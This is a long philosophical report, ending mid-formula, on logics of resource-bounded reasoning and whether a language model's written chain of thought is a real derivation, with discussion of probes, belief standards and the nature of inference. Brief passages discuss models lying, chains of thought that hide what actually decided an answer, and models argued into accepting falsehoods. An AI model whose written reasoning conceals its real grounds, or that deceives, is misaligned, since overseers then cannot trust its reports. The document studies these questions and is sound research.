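If we treat the passenger's three sentences as axioms, q takes 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 steps and r takes 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. (Artemov and Kuznets leave reasoning from ordinary assumptions to future work.) A claim that the agent can learn something in a million steps has a size of more than a million, so a short formula can no longer stand for a long proof. To pass the strong test, a logic also has to record how the steps fit together and which axioms they use. Justification logic does this by attaching a record of the proof to each statement of knowledge.

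The result depends on how one measures proof size. Artemov and Kuznets warn that if every proof has size 1, any logic passes the weak test.

### Effort as reasoning by cases

Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015), in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, measure effort by how deeply the agent has to nest one assumption inside another. Bₖφ means roughly that if someone asks the agent about φ, she can confirm it with at most k units of effort. To reason by cases, she picks a basic sentence, assumes first that it is true and then that it is false, and checks that φ holds either way. Each level of nesting adds one unit of effort.

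Conclusions reached by simple chains of modus ponens are at level 0, even when the chain has a thousand conditionals. For example, the passenger believes p, so p → q immediately gives q, and q → r then gives r.

But modus ponens sometimes requires reasoning by cases. Suppose the passenger knows that today is a public holiday or a Sunday, and that if today is a public holiday or a Sunday, the last bus leaves at nine. Concluding that the bus leaves at nine is still a single use of modus ponens, but the passenger does not know whether today is a holiday or a Sunday. They have to assume that it is a holiday and conclude that the bus leaves at nine, then assume that it is not a holiday, infer that it is a Sunday, and reach the same conclusion. The answer is therefore at level 1.

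This measure has a basis in computation because, for any fixed k and premises of a suitable form, a program can decide in polynomial time whether a conclusion is at level k. If the agent starts with finitely many sentences, everything that follows from them is at some level.

### The price of evidence

In some recent logics, obtaining information uses resources but inference does not. In *Knowledge on a Budget*, Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues (2026) write F_a φ for "the agent can obtain evidence for φ with budget a". Their examples include a robot that uses up its battery as it explores a network of places. A budget can also be something other than a number, such as a set of permissions for reading databases.

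Suppose the passenger can learn p by looking at a calendar, at a cost of 1, and both conditionals by walking to the stop and reading a sign, at a cost of 5. If costs are additive, a budget of 6 is enough for evidence of all three sentences together. It is also enough for evidence of r, and the two inferences add no cost, because in this logic a budget that is enough for evidence of φ is also enough for evidence of everything that follows from φ.

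Majer and colleagues recognise that a tautology may be expensive to establish, as hard mathematical proofs show, and their basic logic does not assume that tautologies are free. But any budget large enough to obtain evidence for something is also large enough to obtain evidence for every tautology, so a theorem with a long proof never costs more than "it is raining or it is not raining". *Dynamic Epistemic Logic of Resource Bounded Information Mining Agents* (Dolgorukov, Galimullin and Gladyshev, 2024) explicitly describes perfect reasoners who buy answers from a reliable source. Tautologies cost them nothing, and equivalent questions cost the same.

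These logics are useful for a different problem. For example, Majer and colleagues define a belief with one budget for finding supporting evidence and another for finding evidence against it. If both budgets are small, the agent believes a claim when a limited search finds evidence for it and none against it. They compare this to the spread of unsubstantiated claims on social networks.

### Where the numbers come from

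The main objection to Solaki's logic is that the modeller can fit almost any behaviour by choosing convenient costs. Suppose a passenger infers q but not r. We can set the cost of the first inference to zero and the cost of the second above the passenger's capacity. If the passenger infers r the next evening, we can increase the capacity. Because every instance of a rule has its own cost, we can adjust each inference separately. The logic then only records what the agent did, much like a knowledge algorithm that is just a list of known sentences.

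Solaki intends the costs to come from the psychology of reasoning. Psychologists have found that people take different amounts of time to answer questions that require different rules, and have studied the limits of working memory and attention. They have often explained a task's difficulty by the number and kind of rules it requires. If researchers estimate costs from one set of tasks and use them to predict how people do on others, the predictions can turn out to be wrong, so the objection is much weaker.

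Psychologists agree that some inferences take more effort than others, but not yet on how much more, so Solaki does not endorse any particular costs. Researchers who think that people reason with mental rules measure difficulty by the number of steps in a mental proof. Those who think that people reason by imagining situations, or mental models, measure it by the number of models a person has to check. Some resources, such as time and the tokens that a language model writes, are easy to measure, but attention has no agreed unit.

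Even so, an ordering without numbers has some consequences. If modus ponens uses no more of any resource than modus tollens, anyone with enough resources for modus tollens also has enough for modus ponens. So if people regularly got the brown card right but the 8 wrong, that would count against the ordering. A modeller could still explain the failure by supposing that these people lacked modus ponens, so testing the ordering also requires independent evidence about which rules people have.

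Klassen and colleagues leave the modeller less room for such adjustments, because the form of the sentences determines the level of each conclusion. But their measure assigns no effort to following a chain of a thousand conditionals, which is implausible for people, and they acknowledge that it still needs to be compared with human performance.

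## A chain of thought read as a derivation

When a reasoning model writes a chain of thought, it seems to do what the agents in these logics do. It draws conclusions one at a time, and each one takes a countable number of tokens.

Suppose a model receives the bus passenger's three sentences, writes q and then r, and answers the friend's question with "yes". On the derivation reading, this text is the derivation by which the model came to believe r.

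Let Γ be the premises available to the model, c₁, …, cₙ the steps it writes, and a its answer. On the derivation reading, the model infers each step from Γ and the earlier steps by writing that step, and thereby comes to believe a explicitly, having believed it at most implicitly before. In the example, Γ contains p, p → q and q → r, the steps are q and r, and the answer "yes" amounts to r.

| In the logics | In a language model |
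|---|---|
| Premises | The sentences in the prompt, and information stored in the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) |
| Implicit belief | Whatever follows from the premises |
| Inference action | Writing one step of the chain |
| Cost | The tokens that the step takes |
| Capacity | The tokens that the model may still write |
| Explicit belief | Content that is now available for use, without further inference |

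The left-hand column comes from the published logics. The pairing with the right-hand column and the name "derivation reading" are original to this report, but the idea has precedents. *Entailer* (2022) describes a system that answers a question by building a tree of sentences in ordinary English. A program outside the model assembles the tree from steps the model generates. The tree counts as a valid chain of reasoning if all the sentences at its leaves are true and each one-step entailment is valid. The paper contrasts this with free-form chains of thought, which it describes as only context for a computation that nobody can inspect. The derivation reading makes a similar claim about free-form text, so defending it requires showing that the text functions as a derivation.

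The premises include stored information because models often use unstated facts. *Leap-Of-Thought* (2020) tested a model on questions that required combining a rule in the input with facts it had picked up in training. The model got 88.8% right. On questions about what kind of thing something is, it got 99.7% right when the stored facts it needed were correct, and far fewer otherwise. The researchers checked what the model had stored by asking about each fact separately, and could correct a mistake by adding the right fact to the input.

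*Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning* (2025) uses "explicit" in yet another sense. It calls a model's beliefs explicit if they appeared in its training data and implicit if the model pieced them together itself. This distinction concerns where a belief came from, so r could be available for use whether the model read it repeatedly in training or has just worked it out.

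The rows for cost and capacity suit Solaki's logic because each token the model writes permanently reduces its budget. However, tokens measure the length of a step, not its difficulty. A model that copies out the whole question infers nothing, yet it uses more tokens than one that writes q.

### Three candidates for explicit belief

The last row of the table is the hardest to make precise. At least three things could count as a model's explicit beliefs at a given point in the text:

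- the sentences it has written in the chain;
- the answers it would give at once, without writing a chain;
- the information that a probe can decode.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes during a forward pass. A probe might estimate whether the model represents a sentence as true.

Two cases help to compare the candidates. The first is r, which the chain should make explicit if the derivation reading is right. The second is a supposition the model makes to check its reasoning. It writes "Suppose today is not a public holiday" and works out what would follow. It has then written ¬p, but it should not count as believing ¬p.

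Treating written sentences as explicit beliefs gives the desired result for r. The prompt contains the three premises, q becomes explicit when the model writes it, and r becomes explicit one step later. This matches the look-up algorithm in algorithmic knowledge. But the supposition then counts as a belief too, so the model believes both p and ¬p. One can instead count only the sentences that the model asserts. Formal proof systems separate these from suppositions by marking where an assumption begins and ends, but English has no such marks, and a model can start treating as true something that follows only under a supposition. Suppositions can't be left out either, because reasoning by cases depends on them. Sampling causes a further problem. The system picks each token partly at random, so a model may occasionally write "not" despite giving it a low probability, producing a sentence it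 would reject if asked.

Immediate answers deal better with such accidents. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, turn them into a measure of credence, or strength of belief. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the replies that express assent, which gives as(p), and of all those that express dissent, which gives ds(p). Then

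cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If the model gives a probability of 0.6 to some form of "yes", 0.2 to some form of "no" and 0.2 to evasive replies, its credence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. One can measure this credence at any point in a chain by adding the question to a copy of the text so far, which leaves the original chain unchanged, whereas the passenger would remember being asked.

On this candidate, a capable model already believes r explicitly before it writes anything, since it can answer the friend's question at once. The question may prompt an inference, as Bjerring and Skipper argue it does in people, but an inference that fits inside one forward pass does not delay the model, which cannot do anything in less than one pass. The immediate answer is therefore a reasonable guide to what the model can act on without further inference. But it has the same weakness as algorithmic knowledge,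 since a model that would say "yes" if asked about q may not use q when answering something else.

The supposition causes less trouble because one can ask whether today really is a public holiday, though the answer may still depend on the surrounding text. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that a model can base its response on everything in the prompt, so no prompt reveals what it thinks outside any context. They add that a model asked about its beliefs probably just gives a reply that suits its training, without inspecting its internal states. Hofweber and colleagues also accept that their measure would fail for a model that can lie.

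Probes use a model's activations, so they don't rely on what the model says. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether probes for truth respond to premises. In one data set, the prompt states that a description of a picture is correct, such as "Four children are playing in some water", and then gives a hypothesis, such as "The children are wet". The probes generally assigned a higher probability to a hypothesis after a premise that entails it. So a probe might well mark r as true before the model has written a chain. However, these probes use the activations for a hypothesis that is already in the prompt. Like an immediate answer, they show how the model treats r when someone presents it, not whether the model represented r before then.

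Suppositions are a serious difficulty for probes. One probe on the model Llama2-7b gave entailed hypotheses about pictures an average probability of 0.51 without the premise, 0.90 when the prompt labelled the premise correct, and still 0.81 when the prompt labelled it incorrect. The model had no access to the pictures, so it had no independent evidence for the premise. On school science questions, a probe of the same type did much better, with averages of 0.50, 0.92 and 0.60 in the same three conditions. A probe that barely distinguishes asserting a sentence from denying it can't be relied on to recognise a supposition, which does neither.

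A probe may also pick up something other than the model's own view. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) used probes to recover which propositions are true in the situation a text describes. Supposing ¬p also describes a situation in which ¬p is true, so such a probe may report ¬p as true when the model has only supposed it. Another kind of probe is meant to detect the answer the model is about to give. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) measures such a signal, which often settles before the answer appears. The signal indicates what the model will say, whether or not it is true. In one set of tasks, it had settled on the model's eventual answer in 8 of 10 cases where that answer was wrong.

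Each candidate fails in some cases, so it is best to combine them. At a given point in a chain, a model explicitly believes φ if it would affirm φ at once and can use φ in what it writes next. A sentence in the chain that asserts φ is good evidence of this, but not proof. A probe can add evidence, especially where there is reason to doubt the model's honesty.

### Standards for belief in a model

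Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for deciding whether something inside a model deserves to be called a belief. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly correct on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it is roughly consistent, gives the same verdict on different wordings of the same claim, and works for combinations such as "φ and ψ".
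- **Uniformity:** the same way of decoding it works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

Accuracy alone is a poor test. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on true and false statements, and one classified scientific facts with 83% accuracy. When they negated the facts, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some other negated statements to the training data raised it only to 53%. The probe had evidently found a feature that correlated with truth in the first set of sentences. Coherence alone is also too weak a test, because many other properties satisfy it. For example, "most Westerners believe this" might behave consistently across a set of sentences without being the model's own view. Uniformity is partly a practical requirement,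 since researchers could learn little about new subjects from a representation that needed a new decoder for each one.

The standards concern internal representations, but one can extend them to the other candidates. Use matters most here, because an explicit belief is by definition one the agent can act on. To test for use, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If researchers alter the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it registers as false, the model should stop recommending the umbrella. In a test of this type, Schouten and colleagues shifted the representations of premises towards falsehood, and the probabilities of the hypotheses that these premises entailed fell by up to about ten percentage points. So the model seems to use this information to some extent. The corresponding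 test for a written sentence is to change or remove it and see what the model writes next.

Requiring coherence can bring back logical omniscience. If an agent's credences obey the axioms of probability and the agent is certain of p, p → q and q → r, then the agent must also be certain of r. A perfectly coherent representation therefore cannot describe an agent who is certain of the premises but has not yet drawn the conclusion. Herrmann and Levinstein require only approximate coherence, which allows for such an agent, but then a missing conclusion should not count against a belief in the same way as a contradiction.

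*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) tests whether a model that believes A and A → B, judging by its answers, also believes B. It calls this logical coherence, but the property tested is closure under believed implication (axiom K), and a model that fails may not have made the inference yet. The results varied between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, and larger models tended to do somewhat better. The models were answering direct questions, so a high score suggests that a model can make many one-step inferences without a chain of thought.

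### Whether coherence norms apply

Herrmann and Levinstein ask what would count as a belief. Hofweber and colleagues ask whether an incoherent model has done anything wrong. They argue that beliefs differ from other representations because a false belief is defective simply by being false. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake, but someone who falsely believes it does.

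A model trained only to predict text has internal states that are correct insofar as they help it do so. Its training text is full of contradictions, so a model that predicts this text well may assign high probabilities to both φ and ¬φ. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that coherence norms do not apply to such a model but do apply to one that developers have trained further to be truthful, because that training gives its states the function of being true.

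They support this with an argument from the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in φ and 0.5 in ¬φ. Its inaccuracy, measured as the sum of the squared distances from the truth, is 0.34 if φ is true and 0.74 if φ is false. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4, which obey the probability axioms, score 0.32 and 0.72. These are more accurate either way, so if the goal is accuracy, the model should not have the incoherent credences. But this ideal also requires the passenger to be certain of r before any reasoning, so it cannot settle what a limited reasoner believes so far.

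If a developer trains a reasoning model by rewarding only correct final answers, the training selects directly for true answers and only indirectly for true steps. On this account, truth may then be the standard for the answer but not for the chain of thought, which only has to be useful.

Hofweber and colleagues also doubt that norms for changing beliefs over time, such as updating on new evidence, apply to present models, since it is unclear what counts as evidence for a model. This is a potential problem for the derivation reading, which is about change over time. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), offer a way to answer it. They distinguish what a model stores in its weights, which resembles a standing belief, from what its activations represent in response to a prompt, which resembles a belief it currently has in mind. The weights stay fixed during a conversation,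 but the activations change with each new piece of text, so a chain can change what a model believes, whether or not the change is rational.

### What an inconsistent model is committed to

The derivation reading also assumes that a model has implicit beliefs for the chain to bring out. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) presents a version of this idea in terms of obligations. An agent who asserts p becomes committed to further propositions and cannot deny them without incoherence. Similarly, a model's answer to one question may oblige it to give a particular answer to another, or rule some answers out. For example, if answering "Paris" to one question obliges it to answer "France" to another, it must not answer "Portugal" or "Venezuela".

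But the information stored in a model seems likely to contain both φ and ¬φ for some φ, given its training text. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so the model would be implicitly committed to every claim, including that the last bus leaves at nine and that it leaves at ten. Saying that a chain of thought made an implicit commitment explicit would then tell us nothing, because it would be true whatever the chain concluded. There are several ways to repair the notion of implicit commitment.

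One option is to restrict the premises. *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (2018) describes Fagin and Halpern's logic of local reasoning for inconsistent agents, in which an agent has several "frames of mind", each a set of possible worlds. Suppose p, p → q and q → r are true in every world of one frame, and q is false in every world of another. Then r follows in the first frame, and the contradiction with the second does no harm as long as the agent doesn't combine the two. For a language model, a conversation might serve as a frame. Goldstein and Levinstein consider a similar idea, that each session with a model produces a different agent with its own beliefs. But it is hard to say where a frame ends, because a model can combine stored facts from different subjects in a single answer.

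Another repair is to keep all the premises and weaken the logic. In Levesque's logic of explicit belief, a sentence can be both true and false in the same situation, so a contradiction no longer implies everything. But modus ponens also fails. The conditional p → q is short for "not p, or q". If p is both true and false in some situation, p and p → q are both true there, even if q is not. So q does not follow, and the passenger is no longer committed to r. One could add a stronger conditional that supports modus ponens, but someone would have to decide which conditionals in a model's stored information are of that kind.

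One could also drop the appeal to logic and count a model as committed to whatever it would accept after more reasoning. This fits the idea that some beliefs take more work to reach than others. But what a model would accept depends heavily on how the discussion goes. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), researchers presented models with false statements about science, history, geography, biology and mathematics, then argued with the models. One line of attack urged the model to admit that its convictions were only statistical patterns from training. Every model eventually gave up its initial position. On this definition, the models were committed to the falsehoods they ended up accepting.

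It seems fair not to count giving in to pressure as reasoning, but excluding such cases requires a standard for good reasoning, which the definition was meant to avoid. The definition also makes the derivation reading trivial, since any conclusion a chain reaches is something the model accepts after more reasoning.

The most useful repair here is to restrict the premises to the sentences in the prompt and the stored facts that the chain relies on, and to ask what follows from them. In the passenger's case this set is consistent and implies r. If a chain uses an unstated fact, one can test whether the model holds it by asking the model, as *Leap-Of-Thought* did. Under this restriction, the model's commitments are relative to a set of premises, and a different chain may use a different set.

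### Which logic fits which part

In algorithmic knowledge, what the model explicitly knows depends on what counts as one round. If a round is one forward pass, the network is the knowledge algorithm and the text so far is the data. Xφ then means that the model would answer "yes" at once, and the chain works by adding sentences to the data. If a round is the whole chain, Xφ means that the model would answer "yes" after reasoning. The model then explicitly knows r before it writes a word, so writing the chain cannot add r to its explicit knowledge. Reading the chain as a derivation therefore requires a round to be one forward pass.

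The weights contain both stored facts and whatever methods the model has for using them, so algorithm and data are not cleanly separated. The algorithm is also unsound, since models often give a definite answer where "?" would be correct.

With random sampling, the same prompt can lead to different chains, so one run may reach r and another may stop at q. Halpern and Pucella's logic for randomised algorithms gives Xφ a probability, which is the chance that the agent gets a "Yes". The agent does not know how the random choices will turn out, so it implicitly knows only what is true under every outcome. Xφ therefore does not imply KXφ, although it does for an algorithm without randomness. A model can answer "yes" on one run even if its information does not guarantee the same answer on the next.

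The derivation reading therefore applies to a single run. Sampling many chains and comparing their answers can make a result more reliable, but the chains all come from the same weights and may repeat the same mistake.

Step logic suits backtracking well. A model may write q, detect a conflict with another sentence, write that something is wrong, and continue without q. SL₇ similarly records a contradiction and stops carrying the two conflicting sentences into later steps. In a chain of thought, though, the rejected sentence stays in the text, where later passes can still draw on it. Whether the model has stopped using it depends on the steps that follow. A model also writes one step at a time and does not draw most of the available inferences, unlike the agent in SL₇.

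Dynamic logics describe this selectiveness better. When the model writes q after p and p → q, one can describe the step as an application of modus ponens. But chains rarely name their rules, and often skip steps. Suppose the model writes only "Today is a public holiday, so the last bus leaves at nine". It may have used modus ponens twice and written down only the second result. It may have had a rule leading directly from the holiday to the bus time, like the one that Velázquez-Quesada's waiter builds in advance. Or it may have retrieved the implication between them from background knowledge, as an agent in DLEK can. All three accounts fit the text, but they assign the model different rules and numbers of steps.

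Goldstein and Levinstein describe research that traced the intermediate computations in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model answers some factual questions by combining separately stored facts, without writing down the intermediate result. In terms of algorithmic knowledge, such reasoning is part of the algorithm. In a dynamic logic, it would be a series of actions that do not appear in the text. A written chain can therefore be shorter than the model's actual reasoning, or different from it.

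Researchers have already applied dynamic epistemic logic to text that models write, though for another purpose. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *DEL-ToM*, study questions about what characters in a story believe. John puts some chocolate in a drawer and leaves the kitchen, and Mary then moves it to the table. Where does Mary think John thinks the chocolate is? The correct answer is the drawer. A program based on the logic works out the characters' beliefs after each event. Wu and colleagues used it to label the steps in models' answers to 20,000 such stories, and trained a second model on these labels to score new steps. Sampling 1,024 chains per question and using the scores to choose an answer raised the accuracy of a small model, Llama3.2-3B, from 47% to 81%. (They counted the best of several ways of combining the scores, which flatters the result.)

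The agents in DEL-ToM's logic are John and Mary, not the model that writes the steps, so the formulas don't describe what the model believes. John and Mary are logically omniscient because the logic uses the standard definition of belief. DEL-ToM shows that a formal logic can help check written steps, but it doesn't treat writing them as a way of forming beliefs.

### Four conditions

The derivation reading combines several claims, and each of them can fail while the others hold. The following four conditions separate them, so that evidence against one does not automatically count against the rest:

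- **Newness:** the conclusion was not already an explicit belief before the model wrote the chain.
- **Support:** each written step follows from what came before it, or is made likely by it.
- **Dependence:** the model gives its answer because of the written steps.
- **Disclosure:** the considerations that decided the answer appear in the chain.

The claim that the chain turns an implicit belief into an explicit one requires newness. Newness fails if the model could have answered "yes" at once and wrote out the steps only because someone asked. The chain may still be a good explanation of why r is true. A probe that finds the answer before the chain begins is weaker evidence against newness, since the information may not yet be in a form the model can use.

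Support makes a chain a derivation and not just a series of sentences. The condition would fail if the model wrote "Today is a public holiday, and holidays are short, so the last bus leaves at nine". The premises of a step may entail its conclusion or only make it likely, because much good reasoning is not deductive. Support is also the only one of the four conditions that a reader can often check from the text alone, after supplying any unstated premises.

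Dependence is needed because a model can write a valid derivation that has no effect on its answer. For example, it may have memorised the bus timetable in training and would have answered "yes" whatever the chain contained. Dependence does not guarantee support, since the answer can also depend on a bad argument.

Disclosure fails when the chain leaves out something that influenced the answer. Suppose the prompt mentions that the friend is hoping to stay until nine, and this tips the model towards "yes", but the chain mentions only the timetable. The answer may still depend partly on the written steps, even though disclosure fails. Disclosure can also hold without dependence. A model might reach r by way of q inside a forward pass, then write out the same two steps without the writing having any effect on its answer.

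Some philosophers would add a fifth condition, that a reasoner must take the premises to support the conclusion. Even leaving that aside, the four conditions divide the question into parts rather than define reasoning. A chain can satisfy them to different degrees, and some parts of it can satisfy them while others do not.

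## What makes a written step an inference

Suppose a model writes "The buses run on the Sunday timetable. If they do, the last one leaves at nine. So the last bus leaves at nine." The last sentence follows from the other two, so the text expresses a valid argument, but that doesn't make it an inference. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, defines an argument as a set of propositions, some of them premises and at least one a conclusion, and an inference as a movement of thought. A valid argument can exist even if nobody has ever drawn its conclusion, and people often make invalid inferences. Someone who doesn't speak English could also read the three sentences aloud and infer nothing.

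### The taking condition

*What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012) starts with a person who wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. The person knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, concludes that the streets are wet, and chooses their shoes accordingly.

Inferring the belief about the streets from the other two requires more than having it after them, since one thought can follow another without being inferred from it. It also requires more than the earlier beliefs causing the later one. Boghossian imagines a depressive who regularly thinks "I am having so much fun" and then thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought directly causes the second, but he does not infer that there is suffering from the fact that he is having fun.

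Boghossian's explanation is that the man does not regard his fun as a reason to believe in the suffering. This leads to the taking condition, on which a thinker infers a conclusion only if

1. the thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion; and
2. the thinker draws the conclusion because of this.

The condition also helps with two other puzzles. The first is why a mathematician should worry on hearing that a step in their reasoning only makes its conclusion probable, while a scientist need not. The difference seems to lie in the kind of support each takes the premises to give. The second is why it seems impossible to infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic, although the step preserves truth. Ordinary people cannot take the axioms to support the theorem until they have a proof. By this standard, DLEK's shortcut, which goes from a sudoku's clues to any of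 its digits in one operation, is not an inference that most people could make.

### Carroll's regress

It is hard to say what taking consists in. If it is a belief about how some beliefs justify others, young children may be unable to reason. A child playing hide-and-seek can see a friend's bicycle against a tree and conclude that the friend is hiding somewhere else, probably without having the concept of a premise. A less demanding suggestion is that the thinker believes a conditional linking the premises to the conclusion. For the passenger's step from q to r, this would be

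(q ∧ (q → r)) → r

Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* shows what goes wrong if this conditional is just another premise. The Tortoise accepts two premises about the sides of a triangle but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles asks it to accept that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The Tortoise agrees, has Achilles write this down as a third premise, and still does not accept the conclusion. Achilles now needs a fourth premise, that if the other three are true, so is the conclusion, and he is still adding premises months later.

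The passenger would be in the same position. If they accept q and q → r without combining them, accepting the longer conditional will not get them to r, because using it takes another application of modus ponens. A reasoner therefore needs, besides premises, a way to get from some sentences to others. The logics of inference represent this separately from the premises. In SL₇, modus ponens belongs to the inference function, not to the agent's beliefs. In Konolige's model, an agent with every useful conditional among its base beliefs would still conclude nothing without rules.

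Carroll's regress also implies that a chain of thought, however detailed, cannot contain the moves between its own sentences. Before each conclusion, a model could write out the conditional linking the premises to it, but it would still have to get from the longer text to the conclusion, and it does that inside its forward passes.

Boghossian considers the idea that inferring is following a rule such as modus ponens. But following a rule seems to require inference. For example, someone whose rule is to answer every email at once notices that an email has arrived and concludes that they must answer it now. If every inference requires following a rule, and following any rule requires an inference, nobody could infer anything. In the 2012 paper, Boghossian therefore inclines towards treating rule-following as unanalysable.

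By 2018 he thinks the regress can be answered. A direct intellectual impression, which is not an inference, leads a thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion. This taking can then guide the thinker without further inference, as a tennis player's intention to use a backhand if the ball comes to the left guides the stroke. In quick everyday inferences the taking is tacit, like a practised user's knowledge of how to unlock a phone.

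Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, accepts the taking condition but doubts that impressions can satisfy it. In the paper's example, Tom believes that certain spots on a face are a demon's mark and mean that the person will soon die. He sees them on Bob and concludes that Bob will soon die. The spots are in fact a sign of advanced disease, so Tom's impression that they support his conclusion is correct, but the conclusion is still unjustified. Since an impression cannot be rational or irrational, it cannot explain what is wrong with Tom's reasoning. Valaris proposes that reasoners think about the world rather than about rules, and rule out ways for things to be. These ways need not be logically closed, so someone can believe p and p → q without yet having ruled out every case where q is false. This is close to Bjerring and Skipper's use of impossible worlds.

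Other philosophers reject the condition itself. Wright (2012), in a comment on Boghossian's paper, recommends dropping it. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that it cannot plausibly explain all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference. *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) replaces it with the requirement that an account of inference explain a relative of Moore's paradox. Moore's paradox is the oddity of asserting "It is raining, but I don't believe it". A version for inference might be "The buses run on the Sunday timetable, so the last one leaves at nine, but the timetable is no reason to think so".

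### Inference without endorsement

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, set aside questions of justification and ask how inference differs psychologically from association. A strange experiment might leave a person thinking of the sun exploding whenever they think of the American president. Learning that the two are unrelated would not break this association. The person would have to encounter each thought without the other. Inferences, by contrast, respond to evidence. Someone who discovers that bananas are really red will stop inferring that something is yellow from the fact that it is a banana.

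They define a bare inferential transition from A to B by three requirements:

1. A and B are built from parts in a definite arrangement, as sentences are built from words.
2. The thinker's cognitive architecture contains a rule that leads from A to B because of this arrangement.
3. No other factor is responsible for the transition.

The architecture contains a rule if the thinker would always conform to it, barring errors from outside the system or from a lower level, such as a shortage of memory or a blow to the head. The thinker doesn't have to represent the rule, so Carroll's regress does not arise.

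Such transitions can be unconscious. In one experiment that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite, people saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds, and then p for 50 milliseconds, between masks that kept it out of awareness. This made q easier to process. Showing q in the same hidden way did not make p easier to process, although the conditional had mentioned both. An association between p and q would not explain why the effect follows modus ponens and not the invalid inference from q to p.

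On this account, having modus ponens in one's architecture is already an implicit form of taking. The explicit form adds a disposition to endorse the step. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum analyse this as a disposition to think "F(x), therefore G(x)". They imagine a logician who argues that modus ponens is invalid but whose mind still applies it. The logician makes bare inferential transitions without being disposed to endorse them.

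### Does "so" show taking?

A model's chain of thought might contain the step "q, and if q then r, so r". When a person makes such a step, Boghossian treats "so" as a sign of taking, because it is hard to see what the word signifies if not that the premises justify the conclusion. The word is weaker evidence when a model writes it. Floridi, Morley and colleagues point out in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) that explanations in the training text typically contain "because", "thus" and "therefore", so a model learns to write these words where people would. It would be better evidence if the model endorsed the step when asked about it separately and rejected similar but invalid steps, such as inferring q from r and q → r.

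Even that would not satisfy Boghossian, who excludes machines because people do not hold them responsible for their reasoning, but at best hold their designers, builders or users responsible. This exclusion reflects his aim of describing the kind of inference for which one can assess a thinker's rationality. He allows that content-sensitive transitions may well account for what people call inference in machines and animals. He could therefore agree with a defender of the derivation reading about what the model does, and disagree only about whether to call it inference.

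Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account is easier to test. The written sentences clearly have the required structure, though it is less clear whether the activations that lead from one to the next do. The main difficulty is telling whether the model has the rule. Nobody programs modus ponens into a language model, so a model that has the rule learned it in training. One would then expect it to make the step whatever q and r are about, even with invented words or an absurd conclusion. If it writes r only because sentences about Sunday timetables often come before sentences about early last buses, the step is an association, even though it is valid.

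An inference must also follow a rule of logic. A system with a fixed routine that leads from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" follows only a rule about rain. Similarly, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that a person infers "apples are coloured" from "apples are red" only if they also use the thought that red things are coloured. Chains of thought often leave out such premises. On this account, a step like "Today is a public holiday, so the buses run on the Sunday timetable" is an inference only if the model also uses the unstated premise that if today is a public holiday, the buses run on the Sunday timetable.

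The logics of inference require less than Boghossian does. SL₇ applies its rules automatically, and Duc's axiom for modus ponens doesn't mention what the agent thinks of the rule. Solaki comes closest to the taking condition, because her agent can apply a rule only if the agent recognises it as truth-preserving. Each instance counts as a separate rule, so the agent has to recognise that the particular premises guarantee the conclusion. DLEK requires background knowledge of the conditional linking the premises to the conclusion, but its agent has that knowledge for every valid step, including the step from the axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's Last Theorem.

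None of these logics requires the agent to endorse a step in words or conscious thought. The derivation reading takes its notion of inference from them, so on that reading a transition only has to be rule-governed to count as an inference.

### The sceptical case

Some researchers deny that models reason even in an undemanding sense. The argument in Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, goes roughly as follows:

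1. Reasoning is thinking about something in a logical and systematic way.
2. A language model is a fixed function from a text of limited length to probabilities for the next token. Mathematically, it is a Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the present one.
3. Training makes these probabilities match the training text. It does not make the model obey any law of logic.
4. When a model's output looks logical, it therefore reflects regularities in the text, and these guarantee nothing. Experiments find that models often violate logical consistency.
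5. So language models do not reason. What they do is inference in the statistician's sense, which is close to prediction.

The Markov property in premise 2 does not count against reasoning, since a computer running a proof checker also has a next state that depends only on its present state and input. The argument depends on premise 4, in particular on whether reasoning requires a guarantee. People have no such guarantee, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat many of people's mistakes as performance errors by a system that does contain the rule.

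Højer also proposes a way to measure how nearly a model obeys a rule. Let κ(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to continuing text x with y. The model respects a rule r to within δ if

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

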